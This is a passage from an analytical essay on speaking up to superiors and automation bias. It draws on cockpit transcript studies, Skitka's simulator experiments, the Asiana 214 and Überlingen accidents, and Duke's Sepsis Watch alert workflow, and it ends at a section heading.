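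"Speaking up" in the transcripts included much more than challenging a superior, which may explain the apparent conflict with the survey. A captain's own remark about the weather counted, and so did a first officer's comment, "lot of birds here", shortly before a fatal bird strike. A transcript in which only the captain mentioned a danger would still be among the 170.

The two studies also counted different things. Bienefeld and Grote asked what share of their concerns people raised, while Noort and colleagues counted accidents in which somebody raised at least one. Suppose that a first officer has ten separate concerns before a crash and raises each with a probability of 31%, the average in the survey. The probability of at least one appearing in the recording is

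1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

A first officer who kept quiet about more than two-thirds of his concerns would still appear to have spoken up in nearly every accident. Noort and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier estimate that people raise about 44% of their concerns, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because that estimate is a share of concerns rather than accidents.

Fear may account for some of the remaining difference. Crew members in the survey were recalling concerns on flights they had survived, and many of those concerns were probably minor. A pilot who thinks he is about to die has less reason to worry about annoying the captain. Surveys are also limited because people misremember their own conduct, and recordings are limited because they omit any worry that nobody voices.

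Noort and colleagues studied only accidents, so their sample excludes flights that a first officer saved by speaking up. The transcripts can show that speaking up is not always enough to prevent an accident, but not how often it works.

### Speaking up without being heard

For each hazard that someone raised, the research assistants looked at the next three turns of conversation and recorded whether the others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it. The crew always responded well in 82 accidents and responded badly more than once in 33.

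Before the crash of Kalitta 808, a cargo flight, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed. The others were looking for a strobe light that would guide them to the runway, and the captain replied by asking where the light was. The aircraft then stalled. It is unclear from the transcript whether the captain discounted the warnings because of the engineer's rank or was too absorbed to take them in. If he was too absorbed, he might also have missed them from someone of equal rank.

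Crews raised fewer hazards in accidents where their colleagues listened badly, and this held for junior crew in particular, but differences in listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation between transcripts. Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to juniors than to captains, but the statistics for this result are inconsistent. The test value and sample size imply a probability of about 25% that a difference this large would arise by chance, while the paper gives 0.2%. A misprint could explain the mismatch, but the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

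A person can listen well and still disagree. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) examined 45 crashes and near misses, including a near miss by an Air Canada flight in 2017. The pilots had mistaken a taxiway, where four aircraft were waiting, for the runway and had lined up with it. They asked the controller about some lights ahead. He replied that nobody else was on the runway, which was true, and they continued. A United pilot on the ground then radioed that the Air Canada plane was heading for the taxiway, and the controller told its pilots to abort the landing. The controller had answered their question politely and correctly but had not found out why they were asking.

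*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) sorts responses into six types. A listener can do what the speaker asks, decline, ask a question, add information, dismiss the concern, or acknowledge it without engaging with it. The tool treats only the last two as failures to engage. A captain who explains why a first officer is mistaken may therefore be listening better than one who says "okay" and changes nothing. A hospital that measured listening by how often senior staff gave way would miss this difference and could reward doctors for accepting bad objections.

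*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a later analysis of 412 incidents, found that better listening helped crews recover an accurate picture of their situation and that incidents then tended to be less severe. This supports training the listener, but the link may exist partly because less severe incidents make listening easier. A crew with a minor problem and plenty of time can discuss it more fully than a crew whose aircraft is falling.

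### What training changed

Noort and colleagues expected crews to speak up more after CRM arrived, but the share of conversation that raised hazards fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year over the period and was lower after 1981 than before. They report that responses to concerns became more favourable, although their statistics for the average improvement have the same inconsistency as those for junior crew. They conclude that speaking up "improved" after CRM, which does not match the decline in their results.

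The decline need not mean that training failed. A first officer whose captain acts on the first warning has no need to repeat it, and CRM may have prevented the accidents in which crews would have talked about hazards most. Recordings also became longer. According to Pandolfo and colleagues, older recorders kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s onwards keep two hours. Longer transcripts may contain more routine talk, which would lower the share about hazards even if crews raised just as many. Noort and colleagues had no comparison group of untrained crews from the same years, so they could not separate these explanations.

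The changes after 1981 appeared only in airlines from countries with low power distance, a measure of how far people accept unequal power as normal. In countries with high power distance, juniors raised fewer hazards and captains raised more. The odds that a junior's speaking turn would raise a hazard were about a third lower when a country scored 50 points higher on the power distance index, roughly half of its scale. But captains in these countries were no worse at listening to juniors, which suggests that juniors were holding back before anyone had dismissed them. The study used the airline's home country to estimate culture because the pilots' nationalities were unknown.

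A captain can silence a first officer in an egalitarian culture too. Psych Safety's *Present but Useless*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Guo and Yang, describes Northwest Airlink 5719, an American flight whose captain humiliated his first officer before take-off. Guo and Yang argue that the hierarchy was enough to suppress the first officer's warnings, without any contribution from national culture. They paraphrased the cockpit conversations, so their account depends on the original accident investigation.

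Silence has also persisted despite decades of training. Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, surveyed airline pilots, most of whom said that as first officers they had hesitated to share safety information or had felt silenced after sharing it. The researchers concluded that CRM does not adequately teach captains how to make a flight deck feel safe for juniors. Becker, in *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, found that most serious airline safety events between 2000 and 2020 happened while the captain was flying. This may be partly because the first officer then has to spot a superior's mistakes, but captains may also choose to fly the most difficult approaches themselves.

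### When the recommendation comes from a machine

The most common reason first officers gave for staying silent was fear of damaging a relationship. That fear could also affect workers who disagree with an AI recommendation. They should have no such fear about the software itself, but they seldom deal only with software. Hart had to argue with a charge nurse who had accepted the sepsis alert, and naviHealth's case managers answered to supervisors who cared about its predictions.

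Staff may also give the software the authority of whoever installed it. A nurse who says a sepsis tool is wrong may seem to be criticising the hospital that bought it or the senior doctor who recommended it. If the hospital introduces the tool as an expert, staff may trust it on matters it was not designed for, much as the student aviators assumed a pilot would be better at teaching. This extrapolates from research on people, since Milanovich and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate a machine.

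Listening differs more when the recommendation comes from an AI. A captain who hears an objection can check the instruments again, but a fixed risk score stays the same however good the nurse's reasons are, so she needs a person who can hear her objection and change what happens next. A conversational system can respond to her, but if it agrees with whatever she says, its response is no better than a captain saying "okay" without reconsidering.

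Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, studied how the presence of a machine affects whether people speak up to each other. They observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, treating a simulated patient whose ventilator used AI to adjust its own settings. They recorded what team members did immediately after consulting the ventilator's data or asking a colleague for information. After consulting the ventilator, people in the better-performing teams voiced doubts about a colleague's words or actions more often than chance would predict, but people in the other teams did not. After asking a colleague, people in both groups were less likely than usual to voice a doubt, although the result for the weaker teams could have been due to chance.

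People may find it easier to contradict a colleague when they can point to a machine's data. If so, software could both help a junior nurse challenge a senior doctor and make her reluctant to challenge the software. But part of the difference may arise because someone who asks a colleague a question normally waits for the answer, and the researchers counted only the next action. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that staff who rely on a machine to support their objections might stop voicing doubts that they cannot back with its data.

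Neither this study nor the airline research directly tests whether a superior's or employer's backing makes workers less willing to challenge software. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* describes research on human-AI teams as "in its infancy". Researchers could test the question directly by giving nurses the same faulty recommendation and telling some that a senior doctor had endorsed it, others that the hospital required it, and the rest nothing about its origin. Bienefeld and colleagues did not vary who backed the ventilator. They measured doubts about colleagues and did not ask anyone to dispute the machine's settings.

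## Whether a second pilot catches the automation's errors

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. A second pilot can also catch a wrong recommendation from the computer, but only by checking it against another source, and people who have an automated aid tend to check less.

### One student and an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, covers five studies from the 1990s. The first tested people working alone. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press.

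The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so it was 94% reliable on each count. The students knew it could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

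Students with the aid still did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 is the total minus the other results.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aid added about 0.127 correct responses for each event it handled properly and cost about 0.516 for each event on which it failed. If p is the share of events on which it fails, and these rates stay the same, the aid stops being useful when

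0.127(1 − p) = 0.516p,

which gives a p of about 20%. In the experiment p was 12%. The calculation treats every error as equally serious, though, and an aid that prevents ten trivial slips may not be worth one missed engine fire.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they estimated that 82% of its instructions were right, but the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

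Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports several explanations for these results: people save effort where they can, they try less hard when they share a task with a computer, much as they do when they share one with other people, and they treat the computer as an authority. If the last explanation were right, automation bias would be another case of deference to a superior.

Skitka's other studies count against deference to the computer as the explanation. Participants read scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. They saw both recommendations side by side, along with each source's reliability (50%, 80% or 99%), and showed no systematic preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges. If those students had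 looked and still believed the computer, participants in the scenario studies should have preferred it too. But no employer had bought the computer in these scenarios, so the studies do not rule out deference to software that a manager has endorsed.

When one source in the scenarios recommended action and the other did not, participants tended to act if acting had little downside or doing nothing was dangerous, even when the source recommending action was less reliable. Alerts usually call for action, so this tendency would make people more likely to follow them.

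### Adding a copilot

For her next experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students. 48 flew alone and the rest flew in 48 pairs. A random draw made one member of each pair the pilot, who flew and pressed all the buttons, and the other the copilot. Both had to watch the display for events. The copilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Over four flights, the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

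Earlier research gave reasons to think a second pilot might or might not help. People often try harder when others are present, but they tend to do less when they share responsibility. Skitka cites a study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

Skitka reports no statistically significant differences between students working in pairs and those working alone, but does not give separate averages for the two groups. Overall, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

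An experiment of this size could have overlooked a small benefit, but probably not the benefit one would expect from two independent checks. A crew followed a wrong instruction about 54% of the time. If two people each had that failure rate, checked independently, and always acted on what either of them found, the pair would follow a wrong instruction only when both failed:

0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

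That is about 1.8 of the six, or 1.5 fewer than the average. The results varied between crews with a standard deviation of 1.88, so with 48 crews of each kind the standard error of the difference is about

1.88 × √(2/48) ≈ 0.38.

The experiment would very probably have detected a reduction of 1.5, which is about four standard errors, but it could easily have missed a reduction of 0.5.

Skitka counted the buttons that pilots pressed, so her results do not show whether the copilots missed the errors, saw them and kept quiet, or spoke up without effect. The sums may have kept the copilots busy. Rank is an unlikely explanation, because the students were equals until the draw assigned their roles. However, in the study described earlier, the title "pilot" alone made student aviators expect more of a colleague.

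Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Crews who learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Crews who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no measurable effect.

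A short briefing that explained the problem therefore cut commission errors by about a third. These crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and no kind of training reduced the number of events crews missed. Unlike a wrong instruction, silence from the aid gives the crew no occasion to check.

### Professional pilots and accountability

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with professional pilots in two-person crews. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted, although professional pilots might be expected to check more than students, who have little at stake. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped.

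Aviation Today describes another simulation, in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots correctly said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

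In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making pilots of computerised aircraft answer for their decisions would improve their performance. The accountability they imposed had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their handling of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The study also does not show that an airline could make pilots feel accountable by ordering them to.

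The result also limits what the earlier decision rule for overrides can explain. In that rule, blame changes how certain a worker must be before she acts on a suspicion. A pilot who has not checked the other indicators has no suspicion to act on, so a heavier penalty for following a false alarm may not change her behavior.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If a captain asks whether a colleague has checked for other signs of fire, the colleague could therefore sincerely but wrongly say yes. A second pilot would do better to look at the indicators than to ask about them.

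### Who is in charge of the computer

Computers also changed how the two pilots divide their work. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a set of slides on research into new airliners, Earl Wiener lists "shift of authority" among the problems for crews but does not explain which way it shifted. One likely cause is that programming the flight computer settles much of what the aircraft will do, and the first officer may be the one who programs it. A captain who learned to fly on older aircraft may also depend on a first officer who knows the computer better, much as some of the radiologists Barley observed depended on their technologists.

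*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reproduces a pilot's report of a crew that missed an assigned altitude after disagreeing about how to program the descent. An air traffic controller had told them to be at 27,000 feet by a certain point. The captain wanted to make the computer start the descent early by falsely indicating that the crew would use the anti-icing system. The first officer wanted to enter a target five miles short of the real one. Each thought his own method was better, and they lost so much time arguing and programming that the aircraft started down late and crossed the point 250 to 500 feet too high.

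Either method might have worked, but the crew had no agreed way to choose between them, and the captain's rank did not settle the matter quickly. The reporting pilot also complained that captains who had moved from three-person crews sometimes neglected the non-flying pilot's duties, leaving a first officer who was flying to do both jobs. When that happens, nobody is checking the first officer's work.

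A second pilot can catch an error, as in another of Wiener's reports. During an approach to Atlanta, the captain turned a knob to set a heading and accidentally pushed it in, which stopped the autopilot from tracking the runway. The second pilot noticed that the aircraft had not started descending when it should have, checked the display that showed the autopilot's mode, told the captain and disconnected the autopilot. By then the aircraft had drifted towards the approach path of a parallel runway, and a controller was calling to warn them. The second pilot found the fault by comparing the autopilot's behaviour with a separate instrument, and could correct it without asking anyone's permission.

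Wiener concludes that automation requires more training in crew coordination. He had also suspected that automation reduces small errors but increases serious ones. A simulator study he took part in did not support this. Crews made errors of similar severity in an older airliner and in a computerised one from the same family.

### Asiana 214

Three pilots failed to catch an automation problem on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul that hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. Lee Kang Kuk, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, was flying. An instructor, also a captain, sat beside him, and another pilot was observing.

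*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the flight went wrong. The aircraft was too high, so Lee selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. Instead, the aircraft began to climb, because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. Lee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a mode that does not control speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

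The NTSB's longer account, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), explains that Lee misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. It also suggests that the instructor missed the first mistake because he was probably busy with the flaps and Lee probably did not call out the mode he had selected. The instructor's check depended on that callout, which Asiana's procedures required.

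Asiana required a stable approach by 500 feet. At that height the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, so the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. At 1,200 feet a minute an aircraft loses 100 feet in five seconds, so even a brief hesitation was dangerous.

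Lee, who was at the controls, told investigators that he did not immediately abort the landing because he felt that only the instructor had the authority to do so (Lowy and Mendoza, 2014, *Asiana Crash Investigators Point to Pilot Mismanagement, Confusion in SFO Incident*). He was a captain with years of experience, so his hesitation came from his position as a trainee on that flight.

Rank explains only part of the crash. The instructor had the authority that Lee thought he lacked, and he did not act in time either. It was his first flight supervising a trainee captain, and the NTSB named his inadequate supervision as a contributing factor. The other factors were the automation's complexity, Boeing's and Asiana's poor explanations of it, the crew's nonstandard communication about it, Lee's inadequate training in visual approaches, and fatigue. The board did not list deference to rank as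 a contributing factor or as part of the probable cause, which includes the mismanaged descent, the accidental loss of speed control, the failure to monitor airspeed and the late decision to abort.

For most of the approach, the crew did not notice that anything was wrong, so Lee's belief about his authority could matter only in the last few seconds. More assertive pilots might have aborted at 200 feet, but they could have acted much earlier if they had watched the airspeed. The NTSB found that Asiana's policy discouraged flying by hand, and that with more practice at it Lee would probably have recognised the falling speed and added power.

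Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed and wanted an audible warning when it stopped doing so, while Boeing said that nothing was wrong with the aircraft and that the pilots should have aborted the landing. The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and four to Asiana. It found a need for a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the existing one was meant for cruising flight. Such an alert reaches everyone in the cockpit at once, whether or not the trainee feels able to speak.

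### A copilot who repeated what the machine said

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A computer in the Tupolev's cockpit gave a correct instruction and a junior pilot repeated it, but his superior followed an air traffic controller instead. The aircraft collided, killing everyone on board both.

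Each aircraft had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works out whether they are on course to collide. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that at this altitude TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it orders the crew to climb or descend, and the two computers coordinate so that the crews receive opposite orders. The designers expected pilots to respond within five seconds, without asking a controller.

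*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the final minute. A controller in Zurich, working alone across two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?" The controller then repeated his instruction. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot repeated that it said "climb".

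The copilot had no assigned role on the flight and sat behind the captain, who was flying under the instructor's supervision. The BFU's explanation for why the copilot was ignored is that the instructor had no doubt that the controller was right. It found that the crew would probably have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The copilot's low standing may have made him easier to ignore, though the instructor was qualified to teach CRM, which trains captains to listen.

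The Boeing's captain was flying the aircraft alone because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He began to descend about two seconds after the TCAS command to do so. The Tupolev had five flight crew in the cockpit, and their discussion did not produce a better decision than his.

The Boeing's operator clearly required pilots to obey TCAS. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The Tupolev's crew had attended a TCAS course but had never practised with the system in a simulator.

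Neither instruction alone would have caused the collision. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, 1,110 feet below their original altitude. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed beneath it with slightly more than the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet. The table shows the combinations, assuming each crew took only the actions listed.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
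|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | The aircraft move apart | The aircraft move apart |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | The Tupolev passes about 1,110 feet below |

The disaster could happen only because one crew followed its collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and the other followed the controller. A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 followed the same pattern. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after receiving a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft was also descending, following its own TCAS. The 747 dived abruptly at the last moment, which avoided a collision but seriously injured nine people.

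In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, give TCAS orders priority over controllers' instructions. Under ICAO's current procedures, pilots are to follow a TCAS order even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

### When a fixed order of authority is safer

At Überlingen, a rule known to both crews could have replaced an argument they had no time to finish, since the collision came only 36 seconds after the first TCAS order. A hospital team that disagrees about a diagnosis can often examine the patient again, but the Tupolev's crew could not get better evidence before they had to act. They were looking for the other aircraft at night, and the controller had told them it was on their right when it was on their left.

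A shared rule would have settled whether to follow the controller or TCAS, but it also had to favour the better source. If both crews had put the controller first, they would have followed his mistakes too, including a confused flight number like the one in Japan. TCAS works independently of the controller and issues an order only when his efforts to keep the aircraft apart have failed or are about to. It also coordinates its orders to both aircraft, while the Zurich controller knew nothing of those orders. A pilot who overrides TCAS on a hunch may fly into the path that the other crew is taking to avoid him.

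Following a false order from TCAS usually does little harm. According to the FAA, early guidance was that a typical order would move an aircraft by 300 to 500 feet. Larger deviations disrupted air traffic control, and engineers revised the system to reduce them and unnecessary alerts. Reliability matters especially when pilots must obey at once. At a congressional hearing in 1992, a representative of the Air Line Pilots Association said pilots wanted an emergency system that they could trust completely and would treat as mandatory.

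Few recommendations meet all these conditions. In the simulator, the pilots could check the false engine-fire message against five other indicators, and obeying it meant shutting down a working engine. A rule that put the message first would have required them to make that mistake. Adam Hart could see his patient's catheter, the treatment might have harmed her, and no other patient's safety depended on his following the alert. The TCAS rule cannot be absolute. The BFU noted that the Tupolev manual's ban on opposing the system did not mention other factors, such as a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

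An explicit rule can strengthen a junior pilot's position. At Überlingen, the copilot pointed out the TCAS order to climb, which the instructor could weigh against the controller's instruction to descend. If they had agreed that TCAS takes priority, the copilot could have reminded the instructor of a procedure they had both practised, which is less of a challenge to the instructor's judgment. The instructor might still have ignored him, especially while the controller was insisting on the opposite. The Zurich controller had repeated his instruction to descend seven seconds after TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb, without knowing that he was contradicting it. In 2004 the BFU therefore recommended that TCAS orders also appear automatically on controllers' screens.

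## How a sepsis alert passes between nurses and doctors

A sepsis alert often reaches a nurse first, but a doctor usually has to order the treatment. A nurse who passes it on is like the copilot at Überlingen, who relayed the computer's instruction to his superior, except that no procedure requires the doctor to follow the alert.

Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, launched an alert system called Sepsis Watch in November 2018. Madeleine Clare Elish, who wrote *Moral Crumple Zones*, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published an ethnography of the project, *Repairing Innovation*, in 2020. Much of the other evidence comes from the hospital team that built the system. Elish was independently funded but co-authored two of the team's papers, so the accounts are not entirely separate.

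### The path at Duke

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes the path of an alert. Every hour, a deep-learning model calculates a risk score for each patient from their medical history, vital signs, test results and medicines. Every five minutes, a separate check identifies patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis. Both results appear on a tablet as coloured cards. A black card means the patient meets the criteria, and a red card means the risk score is above 60%.

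A rapid-response nurse carries the tablet. These nurses help with patients who deteriorate anywhere in the hospital, and the one on Sepsis Watch duty monitors the emergency department remotely. Under the original rules, she had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every black or red card. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list and tracked whether staff completed the tests and gave the antibiotics on time. If the doctor disagreed, she moved it to a list of screened patients. She could not move a card to either list without the call, and she could not diagnose or treat sepsis herself.

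An alert that nobody answered did not start any treatment. That was a sensible default, because only about 20% of the patients above the 60% threshold later developed sepsis.

### Setting the threshold

The clinicians who chose the threshold could stop an alert before any nurse saw it. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the clinicians wanted no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, so that one nurse could handle them. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven had high-risk scores. If 20% of those seven developed sepsis, the nurse would make one or two useful calls about them and five or six unnecessary ones.

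A higher threshold would have spared nurses and doctors some of those calls, but the system would have missed more patients. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight rapid-response nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. One doctor recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. When no alert appears, the nurse has nothing to challenge, and the only safeguard at this step is a doctor who recognises sepsis without help.

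### The nurse's call

Duke had previously used pop-up warnings, which staff could dismiss with a click. Sendak and colleagues report that the pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Elish (2018) gives a lower figure in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, reporting that nurses dismissed 63.4%.

Sepsis Watch made alerts harder to ignore. The first version of the app let users hide a patient for 12 hours, but the designers removed that option. If a nurse did not phone, the patient's card stayed visible to the colleague who took over the tablet. Managers also received weekly figures on how long patients typically waited on the first list.

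Rapid-response nurses also found phoning unpleasant, at least at first. They had had little contact with emergency doctors, and now they had to phone senior ones and raise a diagnosis. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, calls this a complete reversal of the usual chain of command. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Another told Sandhu and colleagues that pressing a doctor to start antibiotics would be hard because the doctors did not know who the nurses were or what they did. She thought it would be different if she were physically in the department.

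The nurses found their own ways to make the calls acceptable. They avoided shift changes, grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, and asked whether it was a good time. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the ethnography, they also asked after the doctors' well-being to gauge their mood. Before phoning, many read the patient's full record, a step the designers had not planned. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid-response nurses, said they gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call", as WIRED reported in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

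One nurse said that in a typical call she would give the patient's name and location, say that he had come up as high risk, mention the tests and antibiotics the doctor had already ordered, and ask whether the doctor was considering sepsis. The details showed that she had looked at the case, and the question left the diagnosis to the doctor.

Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new system had disrupted relationships that somebody then had to mend. Data & Society says nurses did most of it and that such work often goes unnoticed.

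Being tactful with doctors also delayed the alerts. Nurses felt uneasy phoning with little more than a score, and some waited for more information to appear in the record. A doctor who was resuscitating another patient might be unreachable for an hour or two. Before the launch, half of the emergency patients who developed sepsis had met the criteria within about two hours of arrival, so an hour's delay could use up much of the warning time. Hao reports that nurses decided to call only once a day about all the high-risk patients, which would have been too late for many of them, but Sandhu and colleagues describe grouped calls without a daily limit.

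### Authority without an explanation

Sepsis Watch gave nurses a reason to question a doctor's plan for a patient they had never met. The head of the emergency department's medical staff had told doctors to expect the calls, so a nurse who phoned was following a hospital procedure. The Sepsis Watch team tried to keep the system from looking like an attempt to direct the doctors. They called it a "tool", never used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations, and avoided the term "code sepsis", which might have suggested that a special team would take over the patient's care.

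A nurse who is worried about a patient's breathing can describe it to a doctor, but she could not explain the sepsis score she had to defend. When doctors asked Sarro why the system had flagged someone, she had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm". The designers had put accuracy ahead of explanation, partly because the treatment is largely the same whatever causes the sepsis. That reasoning works for choosing a treatment, but it does not help a nurse persuade a doctor that the patient needs one.

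Staff made up their own explanations of the system. WIRED reports that one nurse wrongly thought it searched records for keywords, and that one doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. These beliefs could have led the nurse to dismiss valid alerts and the doctor's colleagues to accept false ones.

The score also depended partly on what doctors had already done, because the model used information about tests and medicines. One doctor complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a Sepsis Watch nurse phoned an hour later. If he was right, the nurse was repeating his own suspicion to him, so he had little reason to treat her call as independent evidence. The call could still be a useful reminder. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care came from not following up rather than not noticing the illness.

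When a doctor disagreed, the nurse usually gave way. One nurse said she did not argue because the doctor knew the patient and she was only looking at a screen. This resembles a first officer's deference to a captain, but it may also have been good judgment, since most high-risk scores were false alarms. Adam Hart had seen his patient's catheter when he objected to what the alert had triggered, whereas the rapid-response nurse was passing on the alert, usually to someone with better evidence than she had.

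Some nurses liked the role and took pride in the new title of Sepsis Watch nurse. One preferred the mental work to turning and cleaning patients on a ward. The interviews may make the system sound more welcome than it was, because managers invited the participants and four of the 15 had helped develop the system.

### The doctor's answer

The attending physician could stop the alert in a few seconds by saying no, but doctors feared a malpractice claim if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. A nurse recalled that early in the project, doctors asked who she was and whether the call had something to do with a lawsuit.

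The mock-jury experiments described earlier suggest that this fear was reasonable. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had detected what the radiologist missed. A doctor who misses sepsis after a call has also disregarded a warning, and a colleague can testify to it.

Hospitals have their own reason to want doctors to treat patients flagged by a sepsis alert. Since 2015, the US government has required hospitals to report how often they follow a set protocol for sepsis, and it publishes the results. Unnecessary antibiotics may cause side effects, but they are less likely to get a doctor in trouble than a missed case of sepsis.

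Doctors nevertheless declined some alerts and complained about the calls. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Doctors still said a person on the phone got their attention in a way that pop-ups did not. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring nurses to phone when a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. The change spared doctors some interruptions and let nurses stop an alert themselves in those cases.

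Another doctor said she imagined "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down on her and waited for their call. She thought this made her more vigilant. Zuboff described this kind of anticipation among monitored workers, but here the lower-ranking staff were watching the higher-ranking ones.

### After the order

The bedside nurse normally carries out the doctor's order, so she is the last person who can stop the treatment. She may notice something that neither the rapid-response nurse nor the doctor considered, as Hart did. But by then a doctor has endorsed the recommendation, so objecting means questioning the doctor's judgment as well as the alert.

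At Duke, a bedside nurse could not easily protect a patient by quietly leaving an ordered treatment undone. The app showed which treatments had been ordered and which had been completed, and the rapid-response nurse phoned about unfinished ones. At first the rapid-response nurse called the charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on, but the team later told her to call the bedside nurse directly. The bedside nurse could then explain why she was holding back, provided the caller was willing to take her reason to the doctor and not just chase the missing treatment.

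Other hospitals divide the work differently. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) tells ward nurses who receive an alert to notify the provider for direction and document that they did so. A nurse who does this protects herself, whatever she thinks of the alert, and creates a record that the provider knew. WellSpan, an American health system, first had a team of on-site nurses do the screening, then moved it to remote nurses. According to AHRQ, a US health research agency, compliance with sepsis protocols rose and deaths fell under the on-site team, but the gains did not last once its members took on other duties. WellSpan reasoned that remote nurses would have fewer distractions, though like Duke's they cannot see the patient.

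### Stopping correct alerts

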